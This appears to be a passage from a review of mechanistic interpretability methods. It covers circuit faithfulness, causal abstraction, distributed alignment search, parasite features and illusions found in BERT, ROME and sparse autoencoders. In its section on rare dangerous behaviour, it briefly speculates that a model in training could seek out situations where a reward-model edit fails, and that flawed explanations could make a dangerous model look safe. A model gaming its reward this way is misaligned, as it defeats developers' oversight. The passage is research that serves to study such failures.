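In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on prompts that mention Mary two or three times. Dropping repeated names would leave no answer on these prompts. The full model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12 with two mentions and 1.23 with three. The circuit's average logit difference hardly fell, so its faithfulness score (here its logit difference divided by the full model's) rose from 0.90 to 1.29 and then 2.59.

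The circuit beats the model because the test setup determines which name it suppresses. In the full model, an S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names. The hand-made circuit lets the duplicate-token and induction heads read only the second "John", since that is the only repeated name in ordinary IOI prompts, and the test ablates their other inputs. The circuit can then detect only John as a repeat, so it always suppresses John. This does no harm on ordinary prompts, so it would not show up in the score.

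When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with a few extra connections. This suggests that the original circuit was an incomplete description of a single mechanism. But the same heads can work in different ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the prompt names the giver or the recipient first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

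One of GPT-2 small's name movers receives very different signals in the two groups. When the recipient's name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, but when it comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the signals differ even if the descriptions are wrong.

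Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran the broadest test of whether circuits transfer. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people or with "Person X" in place of a name. For each variant they found a circuit with 5 percent of the model's edges and scored it on related variants. They counted a transfer as successful if the circuit did about as well as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. The table counts pairs of variants across three models:

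| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In one group of variants, the box prompts list eight objects and ask what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

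The 86 one-way pairs may not involve different mechanisms, because one variant could need everything the other needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms, though even their circuits had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

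The same researchers showed that a high score can't settle the question. They mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and boxes, and searched for a single circuit. A circuit found on either task alone fails on the other, but the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuit found on each task alone. Most of its edges were also in one or both of those circuits, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms into one.

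One suggestion is to sort prompts by which edges matter before searching. This separated different tasks cleanly, and it separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, it did not consistently do better than random sorting.

The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for single prompts within six tasks. When the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, typically 89 percent of a prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. When the units were single neurons, the figure was 4 percent. With the coarser units, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, so although these circuits look like one mechanism per task, they hardly distinguish the tasks from one another.

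So a model can use the same heads throughout what researchers define as one task, while those heads pass on different information in different cases. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates use different circuits, in some cases with almost no edges in common. Since there is no limit to the number of templates, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. Training models with sparse weights didn't clearly help. The results on repeated sequences suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic for some simple tasks, but the variation between templates is a serious problem for anyone who wants to generalise from a circuit to new wording. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an intervention that should have made the model favour plural verbs made it favour singular ones on a different prompt.

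### Rare and dangerous behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000. An explanation that leaves out the dangerous mechanism and always predicts good behaviour would agree with the model on 99.99 percent of prompts, and agreement would be perfect if the test set contained none of the dangerous ones. The IOI circuits similarly give the right answer on most of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. An explanation with the same fault would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

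The dangerous cases may also turn up more often in use than in a random sample, because people and training processes can seek them out. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of developers who edit a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training, to bring it closer to human values. The model in training may then find situations where the edit fails. They acknowledge that this is speculation. They also ask what happens when Mary has secret plans to give away an atomic bomb, and they expect circuits to do even worse on unfamiliar inputs like this than on the ordinary ones they tested.

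Researchers can make the tests stricter by reporting the worst cases, trying new wording and checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's particular mistakes. Zhang and colleagues regard this last check as necessary but not sufficient. It also requires enough known mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left out an addition task because the models made only seven errors on its test prompts, too few for a reliable estimate. Developers who have never seen their model show a dangerous behavior have no examples of it to check, and how much they can conclude from not having seen it depends on how many prompts they tried and how they chose them.

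## Can different explanations pass the same test?

A test can reject an explanation that makes false predictions, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions. Suppose two researchers attribute different algorithms to the same network, and both explanations get perfect scores. Nobody can tell from the scores which explanation is right, or whether both could be.

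### What it means to implement an algorithm

To judge such descriptions, researchers need a definition of when a network carries out an algorithm. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a more detailed one, provides a definition. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones, and propose a map from the network's activations to those variables. Under that map, the network implements the algorithm if matching interventions on the two give matching outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

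τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps an intervention on the network to one on the algorithm.

The usual test uses interchange interventions. In 2022 the Stanford AI Lab illustrated it with a network that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third aside, and then adds it to their sum, and that a certain neuron stores the intermediate sum. For the inputs 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the neuron's activation from the second run into the first should replace the 4 with a 9 and make the network output 9 + 5 = 14.

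Other hypotheses about the neuron predict other outputs:

| What the neuron stores | Its value on 4, 5, 6 | Output on 1, 3, 5 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Second number plus third | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | any | 9 |

All four networks would add perfectly, so ordinary tests of behaviour couldn't distinguish them.

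Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 170 of 200 swaps do so, the accuracy is 85 percent. Some swaps are too easy. Copying from 2, 2, 6 should change nothing, because the first two numbers again add up to 4, so a neuron with no effect would pass as well. It therefore helps to know what score an irrelevant neuron would get. (Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer alone, whereas this test also includes swaps that should change it.)

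### Learning what to swap

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a neuron of its own. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons that held these intermediate results, but they did find the results after rotating the activation vector, which means describing the same activations with a different set of axes.

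Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such axes by training. It chooses one or more directions in the activation and swaps only the part that lies along them:

new activation = base + P Pᵀ (source − base)

The base is the activation in the run under test, and the source is the activation on the other input. The columns of P are the chosen directions, so P Pᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Training adjusts P, with the network's weights fixed, until after each swap the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

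With DAS, researchers don't have to guess where a variable is in the network. But DAS also makes the test easier to pass, because it is trained to find any swap that produces the predicted answer, whether or not the network normally gets its answer that way.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, came close to doing so for networks with a handful of neurons. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example:

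- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They looked for explanations in two ways. The first started from circuits. They tested every part of the network on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates, so that each neuron's activations split into 0s and 1s in agreement with the neurons that feed it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in all.

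They also tried starting from algorithms instead. They took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms got a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together the two could be matched to the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match.

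These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A perfect circuit with one harmless connection added counts as another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be minor variants of each other. Two different algorithms both passed, which is more troubling than the size of the totals. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), which leaves little evidence to separate one explanation from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. A language model uses its components for many more tasks, so the problem could be milder there.

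Still, some evidence suggests that different explanations can pass the same test in larger networks too. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the whole network has any valid circuit, it has at least that many, because each of the 3,209 can form the final part of one. For language models, Sheng and Fu cite recent work that searched for circuits with little overlap and reported several faithful ones for a single task.

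Stricter tests should reduce the number of explanations that pass. The circuit search tested only whether a part of the network gives the right answers by itself, not whether that part is complete. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it excludes. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

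### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables, however convoluted. They showed that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

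- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as texts do.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If the activations always reveal the input, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify both inputs from their activations, look up what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm then passes every interchange intervention, even if the network computes its answers in a completely different way. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

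The conditions are fairly realistic for language models. The second condition holds almost certainly for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested some. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network and applied this version of DAS to the Pythia language models on IOI. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. When the reversible network had eight layers, the algorithm matched this model almost perfectly at every step, including before training began. It also matched the two smallest models, which never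 learn the task.

An untrained model has no method for finding the indirect object, so the map must have learned to do the task itself. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex maps also scored over 80 percent on untrained networks. But an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small.

Philosophers faced this problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to steps of a computation is acceptable, saying that a physical system performs a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of the triviality argument, because the matches it guarantees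 also meet causal requirements.

### Which maps should count?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The Pythia experiment gives some support for this, because accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as we would expect if the map were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may be learning part of the task too. The restriction could also miss real variables. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear way, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored like this in a pretrained large language model.

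Another reply is to prefer the simplest map that works. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough, so the complexity of the map could be a useful measurement. But this doesn't establish how complex a map can be before it should be rejected. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the model. They never settled how to balance simplicity against accuracy.

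The reply that seems strongest to me in principle is to require generalisation.

Sutter and colleagues trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this point. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under even a very contrived map, but argue that not every such match explains anything. Their example is a child who can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An explanation is useful when it predicts such cases, which a map that amounts to a lookup table can't do.

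This is convincing, but choosing the new cases then becomes the hard part. A map can work on new examples of the kinds already tested and still fail on a kind nobody tried.

### A nearly linear map can still mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that even linear maps can mislead. They start with an invented grammar rule that uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. A competent model shouldn't follow this rule, but its activations probably contain one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can connect the two directions, so that swapping in the activation from a sentence about a woman makes "are" more likely, as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They call such a false connection a parasite feature.

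Their maps were only slightly more flexible than those of ordinary DAS, which uses a rotation. A rotation measures the difference between two runs along a direction and changes the activation along that same direction. They added a linear step on two of the rotated coordinates so that the measurement and the change could use different directions. This was enough to make the gender rule work in Pythia-1B on held-out sentences. They also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

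The carried 1 from MIB's addition task is a more plausible variable than the gender rule, which nobody would propose as a serious explanation. Rotations don't match the carried 1 well in Llama, but the more flexible map does. To see why, the researchers moved the activation to many points on the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. One direction on the plane separated sums that carry from sums that don't, but moving along it didn't affect the answer. Moving at right angles to it raised or lowered the answer by 10. The map had joined two directions that Llama doesn't seem to connect. For subject-verb agreement, which is a real rule, moving along the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb.

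Removing the plane from Llama's activations only lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the plane, though other components could have compensated for the loss.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Ordinary DAS has a related problem. Suppose Qwen2.5-0.5B reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and then has to judge the movie. Let T be the change in its answer when a negative review replaces the positive one (or the reverse). Copying the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 moves the answer by an average of 0.09 T. Copying only the direction that DAS learned there moves it by 0.86 T. Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have found the concept, but here, strangely, part of the activation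 has a larger effect than the whole.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the output's gradient, with one entry per coordinate. For small changes,

effect of copying everything = w · Δ

effect of copying along direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where d has length 1. If we split the activation into directions at right angles to one another, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can exceed the whole only if the other parts together push the output back.

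In their two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w:

| What is copied | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.21 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.21 |

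The halfway direction's extra effect comes from changing the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. The first coordinate alone accounts for the whole difference between the inputs and has an effect of exactly 1, so the halfway direction isn't a purer version of the variable.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding swaps that make the predicted answer more likely. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and w is the same for all inputs, the largest possible effect is

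½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. At 45 degrees this is 1.21. In the last activation before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks and fourteen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Copying the entire last activation before the output has exactly the effect T. The directions that DAS learned had effects larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with a median effect between 1.64 T and 3.00 T depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, so that training aimed for an effect of T instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Starting from the same directions, DAS typically ended about 3 percent away from T. This is good evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

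DAS also had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation deeper inside six smaller models, at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. Most of the excess disappeared when the objective was to match each site's own whole-activation effect. The simple theory is less accurate here, partly because a learned swap can change how much later attention heads attend to the altered position. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58 percent of the total excess.

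A part could have a larger effect than the whole even if DAS has isolated the right variable, because the whole might also contain a feature that opposes it. The change of noun does not seem to be that feature. Some test pairs change a noun along with its number, from "minister" to "senators", but the excess was about as large on pairs that changed only the number, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

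### Comparing a learned part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Copy the whole activation at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in that layer, and use whichever gives the site the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this one. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
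3. If copying the whole activation has no clear effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. For "cherished" in layer 10, the ratio is 8.5, and fixing attention removes 89 percent of the swap's effect. The check needs no training and takes at most five model runs per pair of inputs.

On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this lead is the same kind of excess, so it isn't evidence that DAS is better at locating variables. Interchange intervention accuracy can miss the excess, because once every answer is right, a swap with three times the normal effect scores no higher than a normal one.

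The check measures only the size of the effect, so a direction can pass without being the right one. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a direction can have exactly the same effect as the whole activation while working through a pathway that is normally dormant in the model. The check can also underestimate a site that matters only in combination with several others.

### Can several descriptions be true?

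Some descriptions differ without conflicting. "It adds three numbers" and "it adds the first two, then the third" can both be true of one network, because the second only gives more detail. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases. They count two explanations of the same behaviour, given in the same kind of terms, as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

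Even incompatible explanations may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model doesn't need to know which of two such explanations is true.

Researchers can test all four inputs to XOR, but they can't test every input to a language model. Two explanations of the model can therefore agree on every tested input and disagree elsewhere. If both pass every test, but one implies that the model will refuse a certain dangerous request and the other implies that it will comply, their perfect scores give no reason to expect a refusal.

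An explanation that matches a network less closely can also be the better one. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects match, except for one mismatched pair that it treats as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, unlike plain comparison. Geiger and colleagues suggest that plain comparison may still explain more, because it is simpler and lets us describe the exception as a mistake. But for someone worried about rare failures, the exception may be the most important thing to know.

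The fact that different explanations can pass the same test is a serious objection to the claim that a model uses one particular algorithm, but a weaker objection to the claim that an explanation predicts what the model will do. Researchers can also compare rival explanations by running the model on an input for which they make different predictions, which rules out at least one. They can't rule out rivals that nobody has thought of, so a high score is more convincing when they also report how hard they searched for a different explanation that passes.

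## How have illusions misled researchers?

Researchers call a finding an interpretability illusion when it seems to explain a network but a further test shows that it doesn't. In the cases below, that test was usually simple, and the original researchers could have run it themselves.

### Neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. Researchers often guess what a neuron detects by running many sentences through the model and reading the ones that activate the neuron most.

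Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

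To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether they were a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets but only 14 percent of the random selections, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. However, random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, also showed patterns 82 percent of the time. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but the results give no sign that neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

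Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic of the sentences farthest out in a given direction differs between datasets. The annotators added some noise too, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

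Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. Testing a second dataset or a few random directions would have exposed the illusion immediately.

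### Locating facts and editing them

A good language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where the model stores this fact, using a form of denoising they called causal tracing. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

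They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name.

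To confirm this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to new wordings. The researchers took these results as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

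However, they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better in the layers where its tracing effect is large. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

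Those figures partly reflect how well ROME works. It achieved 99 percent of the possible change at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for anything else to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, and for tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those cases, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. ROME also succeeds at almost every layer, and if an edit works even where tracing finds nothing, its success can't confirm that tracing found the right place.

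Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but that is a different question from where an edit will work. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had guessed that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the new fact, not where the old one was stored. Researchers could have discovered this by editing each fact in the layers that tracing had ruled out. Hase and colleagues cite a dozen studies that used similar edits to validate claims about location.

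### A pathway that the model doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an illusion that comes from the intervention itself. Their simplest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output, which returns whatever number it receives:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit 1 holds the input but is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0. Unit 3 alone determines the output.

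Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second, a difference of (4, 0, 4). We patch along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, d = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference along d is 4 × 0.71 ≈ 2.83, so the patch adds 2.83 × d ≈ (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

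| What the patch copies | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Judging by the output, patching the halfway direction works as well as patching unit 3. But the halfway direction combines two units that do nothing on their own. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch writes that difference into unit 2, which stays constant across normal runs.

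Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS, the method that learns which direction to copy, to look for the signal that encodes which position the name movers should avoid. They searched an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and separately the residual stream just after that MLP. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP contributed little. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100 percent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

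| What the patch copies | Drop in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

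Copying the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Many such parts can exist because the MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions disconnected. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names and templates. The researchers could find such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

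This illusion may also explain why fact editing works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the activation along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits achieved less than 0.1 percent of the possible change. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

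### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They say that these effects are simply facts about how a network responds, and that a well-supported example would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

They also use the three-unit network to argue against the researchers who introduced it. The main test for an illusion removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the patch still works. Unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the one unit that really carries the signal.

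The halfway direction does better on this version of the test, reaching 2.6. If we rescale what remains to length 1, both directions become the same vector and both reach 5. So neither version of the test gives the right result in this network, because the network has only one output number and therefore only one connected direction. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers, and the test did separate the two learned directions there, so this objection weakens the example more than the IOI result.

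The reply also objects that the MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent but changed only 4.2 percent of the answers. A model that goes from 50.5 to 50.25 percent confidence has lost about half of its logit difference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that accounts for half of the logit difference matters. A further criticism seems right. In their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training only had to find a direction that returned one particular answer.

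Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu, Geiger and colleagues more about what a patch can prove than about GPT-2. When Wu's group repeated the IOI experiment, patching along the learned direction gave the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent of the time in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names, and Makelov and colleagues agree.

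Researchers still dispute whether the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, so that patching one reveals it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, whatever its weights, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation. This is a good reason to doubt that the model uses such a direction until there is evidence that it does so in ordinary runs.

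Tanyel and Ayvaz joined this dispute more recently with their work on inflated effects. Their check would flag the MLP direction, because copying the whole MLP activation doesn't move the answer the right way. It would miss the halfway direction in the three-unit network, whose effect exactly equals that of copying everything. They also describe two other responses from 2026. One showed that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. The other proposed training DAS to match the full set of probabilities from the second run, instead of making one answer as likely as possible.

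Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, since everything the model computes at a position passes through it, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output. In the IOI case, copying the whole MLP activation was enough to suggest a problem.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

If a method produces equally convincing explanations for a trained network and for one with random weights, the explanations can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Sparse autoencoders have had trouble with this test. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Since there are usually tens of thousands, researchers have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it. They then score the description by whether a model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

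In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models got automated interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which suggests the scoring wasn't simply broken. The scoring also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small.

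The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been accurate. A network with random weights still passes on information about the word it has just read, and many of its features were active on only one word or a few. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas, but this did not happen in the random models. The score measures whether a description fits a feature, but people had taken it as a sign that the feature was part of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines and measuring how abstract the features are.

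In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In some versions, they fixed either its feature directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
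|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from a causal test, so intervening on the model didn't solve the problem. In the looser version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training could still determine up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²), so this version is less random than it sounds.

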